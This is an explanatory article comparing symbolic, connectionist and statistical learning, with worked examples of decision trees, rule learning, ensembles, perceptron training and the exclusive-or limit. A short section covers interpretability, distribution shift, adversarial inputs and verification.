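# Symbolic, connectionist and statistical learning: how the main algorithms work and what each implies for safety

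## What separates symbolic, connectionist and statistical learning?

Machine learning is the part of computer science concerned with programs that get better at a task by using data. A programmer who wants to filter spam can write the rules by hand, or can give a learning program several thousand sorted messages and have it derive the rules from them. Researchers developed this idea in three traditions, or paradigms, each with its own way of representing what a machine learns and of searching for it. Symbolic learning, which began within artificial intelligence, looks for rules and decision trees that a person could read. Connectionist learning adjusts the numerical weights of networks of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Statistical learning fits models with stated mathematical properties. The choice among them matters for safety because it determines what people have to trust,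 which may be a page of readable tests, a fitted equation, or a file of trillions of numbers.

### Learning from examples

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. For every past applicant, it has recorded the same properties, called features, such as income, age and whether the person already has an account. In *Supervised Machine Learning*, a survey of classification methods, Kotsiantis (2007) explains that features can be continuous (income), categorical (profession) or binary (account or no account). The outcome the bank wants to predict, repaid or not repaid, is the label. Supervised learning is learning from labelled examples. The task is classification when the labels are separate categories, and regression when they vary continuously, like the amount a customer will spend. Unsupervised learning uses only the features and looks for structure in them, such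 as clusters of similar customers. In reinforcement learning, the program tries out actions and receives only a score for how well it is doing.

A good result on the training set, the examples from which a program learns, proves very little. The nearest-neighbour rule, for example, stores every past case and gives a new case the label of the most similar stored case. It makes no mistakes on its own training set unless two identical applicants had different outcomes, and the same would be true if somebody had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. The bank cares about generalisation, meaning performance on examples that played no part in training. To estimate it, practitioners hold back some of the labelled examples as a test set. Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor (1994), in *Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification*, warn that a perfect fit to the training set often goes with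 very disappointing results on the test set.

This failure is called overfitting. Kotsiantis says a hypothesis *h* overfits if some other hypothesis *h′* makes more errors than *h* on the training data but fewer on the data as a whole. *h* does better on the training data because it fits accidents of those particular examples. A common precaution is to train on two-thirds of the examples and test on the remaining third. Cross-validation uses the data more fully. The practitioner cuts the examples into equal parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, repeats this for each part and averages the error rates.

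### Three strands and an older map

A standard source for the three-way division is StatLog, a European Community research project that Daimler-Benz led in the early 1990s. Its members ran about 20 classification procedures on about 20 data sets. Michie and colleagues, who edited the book reporting the results, identify statistical, machine learning and neural network research as three "historical strands" and observe that largely different professional groups had worked on each.

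They use "machine learning" more narrowly than people do today. They mean procedures built on logical or binary operations, above all decision trees, which classify through a sequence of yes-or-no steps. *StatLog*, the project's journal article by King, Feng and Sutherland, lists the tree and rule programs under "symbolic learning", which is the clearer name now that "machine learning" covers all three strands.

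Michie and colleagues describe each strand by what its practitioners wanted from a method. Statistical approaches start from an explicit probability model, so they give the probability that a case belongs to each class rather than only naming a class. They also assume that a statistician will choose and transform the variables. The symbolic strand aims to produce classifying expressions that are simple enough for people to understand, close enough to human reasoning to give insight into the decision, and able to run without human intervention. Neural networks consist of layers of connected nodes, each of which computes a non-linear function of its inputs. According to the book, they combine the complexity of some statistical methods with the symbolic strand's aim of imitating human intelligence, but they do this at an "unconscious" level, and users cannot see what concepts they have learned.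 The field was thus already describing neural networks as opaque in 1994.

The book's first worked example contrasts two of the strands, using petal measurements from 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. The statistical method, Ronald Fisher's linear discriminant, separates two species with a straight line through the midpoint between their centres. The line's slope depends on the shape of the two clusters. The decision tree tests one measurement at a time. A petal shorter than 2.65 cm means *setosa* and one longer than 4.95 cm means *virginica*. Between those lengths, a petal narrower than 1.65 cm means *versicolor* and a wider one means *virginica*. Fisher's lines misclassify six flowers and the tree misclassifies three. Both counts come from the flowers used to create the rules, so they don't show how well either method would classify new flowers.

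Eleven years earlier, Carbonell, Michalski and Mitchell (1983), in *Machine Learning*, had classified learning programs differently, mainly by strategy and only then by how a program represents knowledge and by its area of application. Kocabas (1991), in *A review of learning*, explains that the strategies differ in how much inference the learner does, and that more inference by the learner leaves less work for the teacher. Rote learning needs no inference because the information arrives in exactly the form the program will use. Learning from examples needs more because the program has to get from particular cases to a general description. A tree-growing program and a neural network that learn from the same labelled examples would have the same place on this scale and differ only in representation. Kocabas lists decision trees as one type of learned knowledge and "parameters in algebraic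 expressions", which perceptrons and neural networks learn, as another.

The 1983 map also included a three-stage history, which Kocabas retells. Researchers first worked on neural models that started with almost no built-in knowledge. Work on symbolic concept learning followed from the early 1960s, and from the mid-1970s researchers turned to systems that started with a large stock of knowledge. This history placed connectionism mostly in the past, because theoretical work had exposed severe limits in the early networks. *Review of Machine Learning*, a review of the collection Carbonell and colleagues edited that same year, found "almost no mention of neurological models" in the book. In 1991 Kocabas reported that interest had revived. An earlier work, *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), had divided the field into adaptive control, pattern recognition and artificial intelligence, with no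 separate heading for networks. The paradigms are distinct traditions, but which ones were listed has depended on who was active at the time.

### What each paradigm learns, and how

The differences that last are technical. They concern what the program learns, what quantity it optimises and how it searches. A data set of six points is small enough to show them by hand. Each point has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂:

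- positive examples: (3,3), (4,3), (3,4)
- negative examples: (1,1), (0,1), (1,0)

A symbolic learner might return the rule "if *x*₁ is greater than 2, then positive; otherwise negative", which classifies all six points correctly. A connectionist learner returns weights. With a weight of 1 on each feature and a constant of −4, a single unit computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 4 and outputs "positive" when the result is above zero, which also classifies all six correctly. A statistician using Fisher's method would compute the centres of the two classes, (10/3, 10/3) and (2/3, 2/3), and divide the plane halfway between them. The dividing line is *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 4, the same as the unit's, but if the statistician adds a probability model, they can also say how likely each class is at any point.

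All three fit the training set perfectly but give different answers on new cases. At the point (3,0), the symbolic rule gives "positive", while the line gives "negative" because 3 is less than 4. The six examples don't determine which answer is correct. Another symbolic rule, "if *x*₂ is greater than 2", fits them equally well and gives "negative" at (3,0), as the line does. A model's answers on new cases therefore depend partly on the form in which it stores what it has learned, and the paradigms differ in that form.

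They also differ in how they search. Kotsiantis notes that finding the best possible decision tree is NP-complete, which means no known method is both exact and fast on large cases. Tree programs therefore search greedily. They split the training data on the feature that best divides it, then repeat this within each part. Because they don't revisit early splits, the finished tree may be worse than one they never examined.

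Connectionist training usually changes all the weights a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces the error on the training examples. For a network with several layers, that error is a nonconvex function of the weights, like a landscape with many valleys, so where training ends depends on the starting weights. Researchers in statistical learning often prefer problems with a single valley or a solution that can be calculated directly. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, counts convex optimisation (the single-valley case) and probabilistic modelling among the mathematical foundations on which earlier AI methods often rested.

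Five algorithms can represent the three paradigms:

| Algorithm | Paradigm | What it learns | What it optimises | How the search runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Symbolic | A hierarchy of tests on features | How cleanly each split separates the classes | Greedily, one split at a time |
| Perceptron | Connectionist | The weights of a single unit | Errors on the training examples | Corrects the weights after each mistake |
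| Backpropagation network | Connectionist | The weights of several layers of units | Total error on the training examples | Many small downhill steps from a random start |
| Support vector machine | Statistical | A boundary between two classes | The margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example | Convex optimisation |
| Principal component analysis | Statistical | A few directions that summarise the features | The spread of the data along those directions | Direct matrix calculation |

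### Where the division is loose

Several of these placements are open to dispute. AI researchers and statisticians developed decision trees in parallel, according to Michie and colleagues. The AI researchers drew on psychology and were trying to capture experts' knowledge, while the statisticians found methods based on linear functions too limited. StatLog's editors grouped such techniques by their "essential nature" rather than by the profession they came from, which still leaves room for argument. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection from/into Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Sabbatini, Agiollo and colleagues, 2022) lists decision trees as *sub*-symbolic, alongside neural networks and support vector machines, because it focuses on predictors that people find opaque.

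The support vector machine fails StatLog's test for a statistical method because, in its basic form, it outputs a class and no probability. It still counts as statistical because the theory behind it connects the width of the margin to generalisation. Kotsiantis avoids the problem by giving it a separate section. A decision tree can easily pass the test by reporting the proportion of each class among the training examples that reached a given leaf. Principal component analysis uses no labels and does not classify, so it falls outside StatLog's subject. It belongs with statistics because it describes how data vary.

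The line between connectionist and statistical learning is the least clear of the three. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected that connectionists treat learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling". *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026), a paper on what AI implies about human learning, quotes the remark and accepts the description, but argues that this kind of statistical modelling has proved very powerful. Mathematicians have also found exact equivalences between some connectionist and statistical methods. The labels are still useful if read as shorthand for the entries in the table.

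### Today's systems and four safety questions

The leading AI systems of 2026 are connectionist. Rothschild attributes the field's successes, from large language models (the networks behind chatbots) to programs that beat people at chess and Go, to deep learning, which uses backpropagation to train networks of many layers. He also argues that supervised learning drives most of these successes, even when no person has labelled the data. A language model can learn by predicting each word from the words before it, so the text itself supplies the labels. According to Nguyen, who works at the AI company Google DeepMind, such networks have millions if not trillions of parameters, and researchers can rarely use theory to predict what they will do before running an experiment. StatLog's editors singled out the connectionist paradigm for its lack of transparency. Because that paradigm prevailed, four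 old questions about learned models are important today.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand what a model has learned or why it gave an output. Michie and colleagues argued that it matters in practice because operators who do not believe a system will not act on its advice. Their example is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island where, by their account, the automatic devices correctly recommended a shutdown and the operators disregarded it. The opposite error, trusting a model that is wrong, is just as hard to avoid when nobody can understand the model.

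Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Test-set accuracy is a poor guide to how a model will perform under such a shift. Michie and colleagues call this accuracy an unbiased estimate provided that the split into training and test examples is random, and a random split makes the test cases resemble the training cases. Both the rule and the line from the six-point example classify (300, −200) as positive, with no warning that the point is unusual, although no training point is near it.

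Resistance to adversaries is how well a model handles inputs chosen to cause an error. One such input is an adversarial example, which someone has changed slightly so that the model misjudges it. Suppose a true positive lies at (2.1, 2.1). An attacker who can lower each feature by 0.2 flips the output of both the rule and the line. This can happen even if both scored well on a test set, because test cases are drawn at random and the attacker looks for the worst case.

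Verification means proving mathematically that a trained model has a stated property for every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only a sample of inputs. It requires a specification, a precise statement of what the system should and should not do. For the six-point models, the proof takes one line. If both features are above 3, then *x*₁ is above 2 and *x*₁ + *x*₂ is above 6, so both models classify every point in that region as positive, including the infinitely many that are never tested. The same kind of statement is far harder to prove for a network with many layers, and nobody has yet written a specification for much of what people want from a language model.

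## How does a symbolic learner build a decision tree or a set of rules?

Many programs that learn decision trees descend from ID3, which the computer scientist Ross Quinlan developed in the late 1970s. In *Induction of Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) traces ID3 to a challenge from Donald Michie, who wanted a program to decide, from features of a chess position alone, whether the side with a king and knight would lose to a king and rook within a fixed number of moves. Experts could have supplied rules for such tasks, but interviews typically yielded only a few per person per day, and a complex task could need thousands.

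### How ID3 grows a tree

Quinlan's worked example has 14 Saturday mornings. Each has four features: outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), temperature (hot, mild or cool), humidity (high or normal) and wind (yes or no). Nine mornings suit some unnamed activity and five don't. ID3 builds a tree from the top down:

1. If all the examples at a node belong to one class, make the node a leaf with that class.
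2. Otherwise, calculate for each unused feature how much a test on it would reduce the mixture of classes.
3. Split the examples on the feature with the largest reduction, with one branch for each value.
4. Repeat the procedure on each branch, using only the examples that reached it.

The measure of mixture is entropy. If a fraction *pᵢ* of the examples in a set *S* belongs to class *i*, then

Entropy(*S*) = −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

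Entropy is 0 bits when all the examples share a class and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they are evenly divided. For nine suitable mornings and five unsuitable ones it is 0.940 bits. The information gain of a feature *A* is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy after it, weighted by the size of each branch:

Gain(*S*, *A*) = Entropy(*S*) − Σᵥ (|*Sᵥ*| / |*S*|) Entropy(*Sᵥ*)

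where *Sᵥ* contains the examples in which *A* has the value *v*. Splitting on outlook puts five mornings under "sunny" (two suitable, three not), four under "overcast" (all suitable) and five under "rain" (three suitable, two not). The two mixed branches have an entropy of 0.971 bits each and the overcast branch has none, so the weighted average is 0.694 and the gain is 0.246 bits. Humidity gains 0.151 bits, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029.

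ID3 therefore puts outlook at the root. The overcast examples all belong to one class, so that branch ends in a leaf. Humidity perfectly separates the classes under "sunny", and wind separates them under "rain". The finished tree has eight nodes, five of them leaves, and never tests temperature.

The calculation is fast because its running time grows in proportion to the number of examples, features and nodes. For large training sets, ID3 could start from a random subset, grow a tree, add some of the examples that the tree got wrong and grow a new tree. Quinlan reports that this worked on sets of up to 30,000 examples. In one chess task with 715 distinct positions, trees grown from a fifth of the positions correctly classified more than 84% of the rest.

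### What C4.5 and CART changed

Two later standard algorithms, CART and C4.5, differ from ID3 in how they handle numbers, choose splits and limit the size of the tree. Leo Breiman and three colleagues published CART, short for classification and regression trees, in 1984. Quinlan published C4.5 in 1993.

A numeric feature such as income has too many values to give each one its own branch. The learner usually sorts the values in the training set, treats the midpoint between each neighbouring pair as a possible threshold, and evaluates each threshold as a yes-or-no test. Shavlik, Mooney and Towell (1991), in *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms*, note that *N* examples produce at most *N* − 1 such splits for each numeric feature.

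Information gain is also biased towards features with many values. If the 14 mornings had serial numbers, splitting on the number would produce 14 pure branches and the maximum gain of 0.940 bits, yet it would be useless for classifying a fifteenth morning. Quinlan's correction, which C4.5 adopted, is the gain ratio. It divides the gain by the entropy of the split itself, which measures how finely the feature divides the examples, regardless of class. Outlook scores 0.246 / 1.577 = 0.156 and humidity 0.151 / 1 = 0.151, so outlook stays narrowly ahead. Even so, the serial number would score 0.940 / 3.807 = 0.247 and still win, so the user has to remove such features by hand.

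CART allows only two branches per split and usually measures how mixed a set is by its Gini impurity, 1 − Σᵢ *pᵢ*². This is the probability that two examples drawn at random from the set, with replacement, belong to different classes. It is 0 for a pure set, 0.5 for an even division between two classes and 0.459 for the 14 mornings.

The remaining change handles noise. Quinlan shows that one wrong label among the 14 mornings increases the smallest correct tree from eight nodes to twelve, because fitting the error takes extra tests. His remedy is to split on a feature only if a chi-squared test rejects, with high confidence (99%, for example), the hypothesis that the feature is irrelevant. The test estimates how easily chance could produce the apparent link between the feature and the labels. But stopping this way can end a branch too early when two features are informative only in combination.

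CART and C4.5 avoid this by growing a large tree and then pruning it. CART adds a penalty α for each leaf to the tree's errors, and removes a branch if doing so lowers the total. Suppose a branch with four leaves makes two errors, and a single leaf in its place would make four. The totals are 2 + 4α for the branch and 4 + α for the leaf, so CART prunes the branch if α is above 2/3. Cross-validation can select α. C4.5 instead estimates each leaf's error to be higher than its training error, and adds more when the leaf has few examples. It replaces a branch with a single leaf if the leaf's estimated error is no higher than the branch's.

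### Why a small change can produce a different tree

The six points from the previous section show that the choice of root can be arbitrary. With three positive and three negative examples, the entropy is 1 bit. The possible thresholds for *x*₁ are 0.5, 2 and 3.5. Splitting at 0.5 or 3.5 gains only 0.191 bits, while splitting at 2 leaves two pure branches and gains the full bit. Splitting *x*₂ at 2 does the same, and a program might break the tie by taking whichever feature comes first in the file.

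Suppose it chooses *x*₁, and then someone corrects one measurement, moving the negative example (1,1) to (3.2,1). On *x*₁ that example now lies between the positive examples at 3 and 4, so no threshold on *x*₁ separates the classes. The best threshold on *x*₁ gains 0.459 bits, while the test on *x*₂ still gains 1 bit and so becomes the root. The new tree classifies the point (5,0) as negative, though the old tree classified it as positive and it is far from the example that moved.

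Decision trees are called unstable because a small change in the data can change which test is chosen near the root when two tests score almost equally, and every test below depends on that choice. An auditor who approves one tree may therefore face quite different tests after the next retraining, even if accuracy has hardly changed. A linear boundary can instead tilt to fit the changed data. For example, the line 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 13 separates the altered examples and still puts (5,0) on the positive side.

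### Learning rules directly

Every path from the root of a tree to a leaf is a rule. The tree for the 14 mornings has three rules for suitable mornings: overcast; sunny with normal humidity; and rain without wind. A program can also learn rules without growing a tree. Mooney (2003), in the handbook chapter *Machine Learning*, describes the standard method, called covering. The program learns one rule that covers many examples of a class and no examples of other classes, sets aside the examples the rule covers, and repeats until no examples of that class remain.

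To build a rule, it usually starts with one that has no conditions and so covers everything, then adds conditions until no negative examples are left. FOIL, a program Quinlan published in 1990, scores each candidate condition by

Gain = *p′* × [log₂(*p′* / (*p′* + *n′*)) − log₂(*p* / (*p* + *n*))]

where the rule covers *p* positive and *n* negative examples before the condition and *p′* and *n′* after it. The first factor rewards conditions that keep many positive examples, and the bracket rewards a higher proportion of them.

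On the 14 mornings, "overcast" scores 2.55 and "normal humidity" scores 2.49, so the first rule is "if overcast, then suitable", which covers four mornings. Covering the other five suitable mornings takes three more rules: normal humidity without wind; mild with normal humidity; and, after a tie, rain without wind. The covering method produces four rules where the tree needed three. Both sets fit all 14 mornings, but they give different results for a mild, rainy, windy morning with normal humidity, which the tree classifies as unsuitable and the third rule classifies as suitable.

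Both methods so far require a table with one row per example and a fixed list of features. Inductive logic programming removes this restriction by learning rules about relations. In Mooney's example, the program receives facts about a family, such as "Tom is Cindy's brother" and "Cindy is Frank's parent", along with pairs of people who are or aren't uncle and nephew. It can learn that X is the uncle of Y if X is the brother of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. This rule applies to families of any size. FOIL finds such rules by the same greedy specialisation, except that each new condition may introduce people who aren't in the conclusion, such as Z. There are far more possible conditions to consider, so in 2003 these systems could handle only a few thousand examples, while programs that use feature tables could handle millions. Researchers had nevertheless used them to find readable rules for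 predicting which chemicals cause cancer.

### Leaves and rules that cover few examples

A set of rules for a class is a disjunction, meaning that the class applies if any of the rules holds. A small disjunct is a rule or leaf that covers few training examples, such as "mild with normal humidity", which covers two of the 14 mornings. Small disjuncts tend to err more often on new cases than rules that cover many examples.

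If 70% of all cases in some region are positive, two training examples from that region will both be positive 49% of the time. The resulting leaf will look perfect but be wrong about 30% of new cases. Twenty examples would all be positive less than 0.1% of the time, so a pure leaf of that size is much better evidence. The search increases the risk of error because it compares many possible splits and keeps those that look purest, including some that look pure only by chance. Quinlan warned that a feature with many values breaks the training set into very small subsets whose trees may predict poorly.

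Pruning removes many small disjuncts, but some of them describe real but rare conditions, such as an uncommon disease. Overall accuracy can hide errors on these rare cases. A leaf that covers 1% of cases and misclassifies 30% of them adds only 0.3 percentage points to the total error rate, though the people misclassified may all belong to the same unusual group.

### Greedy search and optimal trees

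Greedy search can miss the best tree even with only eight examples. Suppose a label is positive exactly when two yes-or-no features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, differ, and there are two examples of each combination. Either feature alone has zero gain. A third feature that matches the label in six of the eight examples, with one mismatch in each class, has a gain of 0.19 bits, so greedy search puts it at the root. If the tree is limited to two levels of tests, it misclassifies two examples, whereas a tree that tests only *x*₁ and *x*₂ misclassifies none. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that with more features, a tree may need exponentially many leaves to express this kind of pattern, while decision diagrams, which let branches rejoin, can express it compactly.

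An optimal-tree method searches for the tree with the fewest training errors within a size limit, often with a penalty for each additional leaf or test. Because it must consider combinations of tests, the worst-case number of subproblems is on the order of (2*k*)ᵈ for *k* yes-or-no features and *d* levels. For 100 features and four levels, that is 1.6 billion. The leading methods reduce this work by solving the left and right branches of a split separately and storing the solutions for reuse. They also calculate bounds that rule out groups of trees without examining them.

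ConTree, a program by Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025), in *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, uses a simple bound. If the best tree for one threshold makes ten more errors than the best tree found so far, moving the threshold past ten or fewer examples cannot produce a better one, so the program skips those positions. On 16 data sets it found provably optimal two-level trees in 0.3 seconds or less. With four levels it finished 12 of the 16 within four hours. These are some of its running times:

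| Data set | Examples | Features | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1,097 | 4 | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 s |
| Skin | 196,045 | 3 | 10 s | 211 s |
| Avila | 10,430 | 10 | 24 s | 4,195 s |
| Fault | 1,552 | 27 | 55 s | 12,331 s |
| Eeg | 11,984 | 14 | 136 s | over 4 hours |

A dataset with more examples doesn't necessarily take longer. Skin has more than 100 times as many examples as Fault but took a small fraction of the time, and it has only three features to combine. The three-level trees were on average 5% more accurate on test data than CART's.

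Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, cite a lower estimate of the benefit, with an average gap of one to two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees and up to ten on some data sets. They also found that greedy choices do the most damage near the root. Their program, SPLIT, therefore searches the top levels exhaustively, assuming greedy splits below them, and then improves the lower branches. On bicycle rental data, with a limit of five levels, SPLIT lost little quality and took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for an exact method. They prove that for any depth limit there are data on which SPLIT is almost always right and a greedy tree does barely better than chance.

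Work from 2026 has made the search faster, but depth is still the main obstacle. van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović (2026), in *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees*, compared 18 ways of ordering the search. At larger depths, the search reached their 15-minute limit on almost every data set under all 18. The quality of the tree a program returns when time runs out is therefore important. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026), in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, warn that an interrupted exact search can leave an unbalanced tree that is worse than a greedy one. Their method starts near the greedy tree and widens the search. In the tests by van der Linden and colleagues, Kiossou and colleagues' method improved on ConTree's interim results for deeper trees but did not prove any tree optimal in the time allowed.

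In *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, Tu and Fan (2026) restrict the search to a small set of candidate features and merge examples that become identical once the other features are dropped. Merging made an exact method up to 121 times faster without changing the best tree for those candidates. A second version replaces the candidates as it goes and can return deeper trees, but it may never try a set that contains all the features used by the best tree overall.

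An optimal tree is one that best fits the training set, and finding one doesn't remove instability. In the six-point example, "*x*₁ greater than 2" and "*x*₂ greater than 2" are both optimal. Larger data sets have similar ties and near-ties. On a spam-filtering data set, Babbar and colleagues' software found 850 different trees that scored within 0.01 of the optimum, where the score was the error rate plus 0.02 per leaf.

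### Many trees instead of one

Tree ensembles use this variety by combining many trees. A random forest grows each tree on its own random sample, drawn with replacement from the training set. Each sample is the same size as the training set but contains, on average, about 63% of its distinct examples. At each split, the program considers only a random selection of features. The trees then vote, or the program averages their outputs if the prediction is numeric. On the six points, with one random feature available per split, about half the trees would test *x*₁ and half *x*₂. The vote at (5,0) would be close to even, which reveals an ambiguity that neither tree shows alone. Moving the point (1,1) would not affect the roughly one-third of trees whose samples did not include it.

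Boosting builds trees in sequence, each one to reduce the remaining errors. Early versions gave more weight to misclassified examples before growing the next tree. Gradient boosting fits each new tree to the remaining errors. Suppose a program is learning to predict spending from three customers who spent 10, 20 and 60 euros. Its starting prediction is their average, 30, which leaves errors of −20, −10 and +30. A small tree that separates the third customer from the others predicts −15 for the first two and +30 for the third. The program adds a fraction of these corrections, say a tenth, so its predictions become 28.5, 28.5 and 33. It then calculates the new errors and grows another tree, often repeating the process hundreds of times.

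Mooney described voting over several trees as the most effective recent improvement to tree learning, and ensembles remain highly competitive on tabular data. But they lack a single tree's short list of tests, which a person could follow from start to finish. A forest of 500 trees with 30 leaves each contains 15,000 rules, and every prediction combines 500 of them.

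## How do perceptrons and backpropagation networks learn?

A decision tree stores what it has learned as tests that a person can list. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt wanted a model of learning that keeps no such record. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) contrasts two views of memory. On the first, the brain keeps coded images of what it has sensed, so anyone who knew the code could in principle work out exactly what an organism remembers. On the second, which Rosenblatt calls "connectionist" and adopts, experience only changes the connections between cells, making some responses more likely than others. His perceptron had a retina of sensors wired at random to a layer of association units, which fed a few response units. A unit fired if the sum of its incoming signals reached a threshold.

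Rosenblatt's 1958 paper describes several ways for units to gain or lose strength. His later error-correction procedure is now known as the perceptron rule, and a single output unit is enough to show how it works.

### The perceptron rule on six points

As in the first section, the unit outputs "positive" if its score is above zero. The constant *b* is called the bias:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

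Let the label *y* be +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. Training takes the examples one at a time. If *y* times the score is above zero, the unit is right and nothing changes. Otherwise, the rule adds *y* times the example to the weights and *y* to the bias:

*w* ← *w* + *yx*,  *b* ← *b* + *y*

This raises the score of a positive example that the unit got wrong and lowers the score of a negative one. Starting from zero, with the six points from the first section in the order (3,3), (1,1), (4,3), (3,4), (0,1), (1,0), the rule makes these corrections:

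| Correction | Example | Label | Score before | New *w*₁, *w*₂, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3,3) | +1 | 0 | 3, 3, 1 |
| 2 | (1,1) | −1 | 7 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 3 | (0,1) | −1 | 2 | 2, 1, −1 |
| 4 | (1,0) | −1 | 1 | 1, 1, −2 |
| 5 | (1,1) | −1 | 0 | 0, 0, −3 |
| 6 | (4,3) | +1 | −3 | 4, 3, −2 |
| 7 | (0,1) | −1 | 1 | 4, 2, −3 |
| 8 | (1,0) | −1 | 1 | 3, 2, −4 |
| 9 | (1,1) | −1 | 1 | 2, 1, −5 |

After the ninth correction, early in the third pass through the data, the unit classifies all six points correctly, and its boundary is the line 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 5. Progress before then is uneven. After the fourth correction, only (1,1) is still misclassified, but correcting that error sets both feature weights to zero, so the unit classifies every point as negative.

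The perceptron rule stops at the first line that separates the examples, and the order of the examples affects which line it finds. The line found here, 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 5, gives (3,0) a score of 1, so the point is classified as positive. Because the six points are symmetrical, swapping the two features throughout the sequence produces the mirror-image line, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 5, which classifies (3,0) as negative. A support vector machine would find *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 4 in either case, because that line has the widest margin.

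### Why the corrections must stop

The perceptron convergence theorem says that if any weights classify every training example correctly, the perceptron learning rule will find such weights after a finite number of corrections. This holds for any starting weights and any order of examples, as long as every example keeps recurring. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, credits the theorem to Rosenblatt and his collaborators. He says the early proofs were unclear enough that "reasonable men" doubted whether the theorem was true, and he gives a very short proof.

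To follow it, treat the bias as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1, so that (3,3) becomes (3,3,1), and start with all the weights at zero. Let *R* be the length of the longest example. Let *u* be a set of correct weights, scaled to length 1, for which *y*(*u*·*x*) is at least some positive number *γ* on every example. The proof then compares two rates of growth:

1. Each correction adds *yx* to *w*, which increases *u*·*w* by at least *γ*. After *n* corrections, *u*·*w* is at least *nγ*. Because *u* has length 1, the length of *w* is also at least *nγ*.
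2. The rule makes a correction only when *y*(*w*·*x*) is zero or negative. The new squared length is |*w*|² + 2*y*(*w*·*x*) + |*x*|², so it exceeds the old one by at most *R*². After *n* corrections, |*w*|² is at most *nR*².

Together these give *n*²*γ*² ≤ *nR*², so *n* ≤ *R*²/*γ*². The length of the weight vector must grow at least in proportion to *n* but no faster than √*n*, so the number of corrections is finite.

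For the six points, the longest example is (4,3,1), so *R*² = 26. The best *u* points in the direction (0.5, 0.5, −2), which gives *γ*² = 2/9 and a limit of 117 corrections. The limit is much higher than the nine corrections the rule needed because it is based on the worst case at every step. For example, it allows the squared length of the weights to reach 9 × 26 = 234 after nine corrections, but the actual figure is 30.

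Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading AI researchers at MIT, thought people made too much of this guarantee. In *Perceptrons* (1969), they point out that a physical machine has only finitely many weight settings, so trying them all in turn would also find a correct one eventually. The important question is how long learning takes, and they found that for some geometric patterns the time grows faster than exponentially with the number of points in the image.

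The theorem also gives no guarantee when no line separates the classes. In that case, the rule keeps correcting the weights forever. With a finite training set, the weights eventually repeat, and Shavlik and colleagues had their program stop when it detected a repeat.

### What a single unit cannot compute

The standard example of such a case is exclusive-or, the pattern that defeated greedy tree search in the previous section. It is positive when exactly one of two features is 1. A single unit would have to satisfy four conditions:

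- for (0,0): *b* ≤ 0
- for (0,1): *w*₂ + *b* > 0
- for (1,0): *w*₁ + *b* > 0
- for (1,1): *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the second and third gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Adding the first and fourth gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. Both can't be true, so no such weights exist. If the perceptron rule takes the four cases in this order, starting from zero, it gets every one wrong. The four corrections cancel out, so it ends the pass back at zero and repeats the same errors on the next.

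Minsky and Papert's perceptron takes many simple yes-or-no measurements of an image and decides by a weighted vote. Learning sets the weights but leaves the measurements fixed. Minsky and Papert also proved limits on what any choice of weights can achieve when each measurement covers only part of the image. For example, if each measurement covers only a small region, no weights let the perceptron tell whether a figure is all in one piece.

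Their proof needs only four long figures, which differ at the left end, the right end or both. The first is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces, so classifying these figures is exclusive-or again, with the two ends as the features. No measurement is wide enough to cover both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the total, whatever the other end looks like. If each change alone pushes the total over the threshold, both together push it further over, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected.

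Wider measurements help, but some tasks require impractically wide ones. Minsky and Papert found that on a grid of 100 by 100 points, a perceptron that detects connectedness needs measurements that each cover many hundreds of points. To tell whether the number of black points is odd, a perceptron needs at least one measurement that covers the whole image.

A network with hidden units, which are neither inputs nor outputs, can compute exclusive-or. For example, the first hidden unit can output 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is above 0.5, and the second if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is above 1.5. The output unit then subtracts the second value from the first and classifies the input as positive if the result is above 0.5.

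| Input | First hidden unit (at least one) | Second hidden unit (both) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | negative |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | positive |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | positive |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | negative |

The hidden units represent both positive cases as (1,0), a point that a straight line separates from (0,0) and (1,1). Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams observe in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network without hidden units must use its inputs as they are coded, so it maps similar inputs to similar outputs. Exclusive-or, however, requires the same output for the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), which have no values in common.

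Many people took the 1969 book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Papert (1988) objected that it had shown only that one-layer perceptrons have serious limits, though he admitted that what the book suggested was misleading. In its final chapter, Minsky and Papert gave their intuitive judgment that adding layers would lead nowhere, and called for research to settle the matter. Minsky correctly insisted in a later online comment that better training methods don't refute any of the theorems, because the theorems concern whether suitable weights exist at all.

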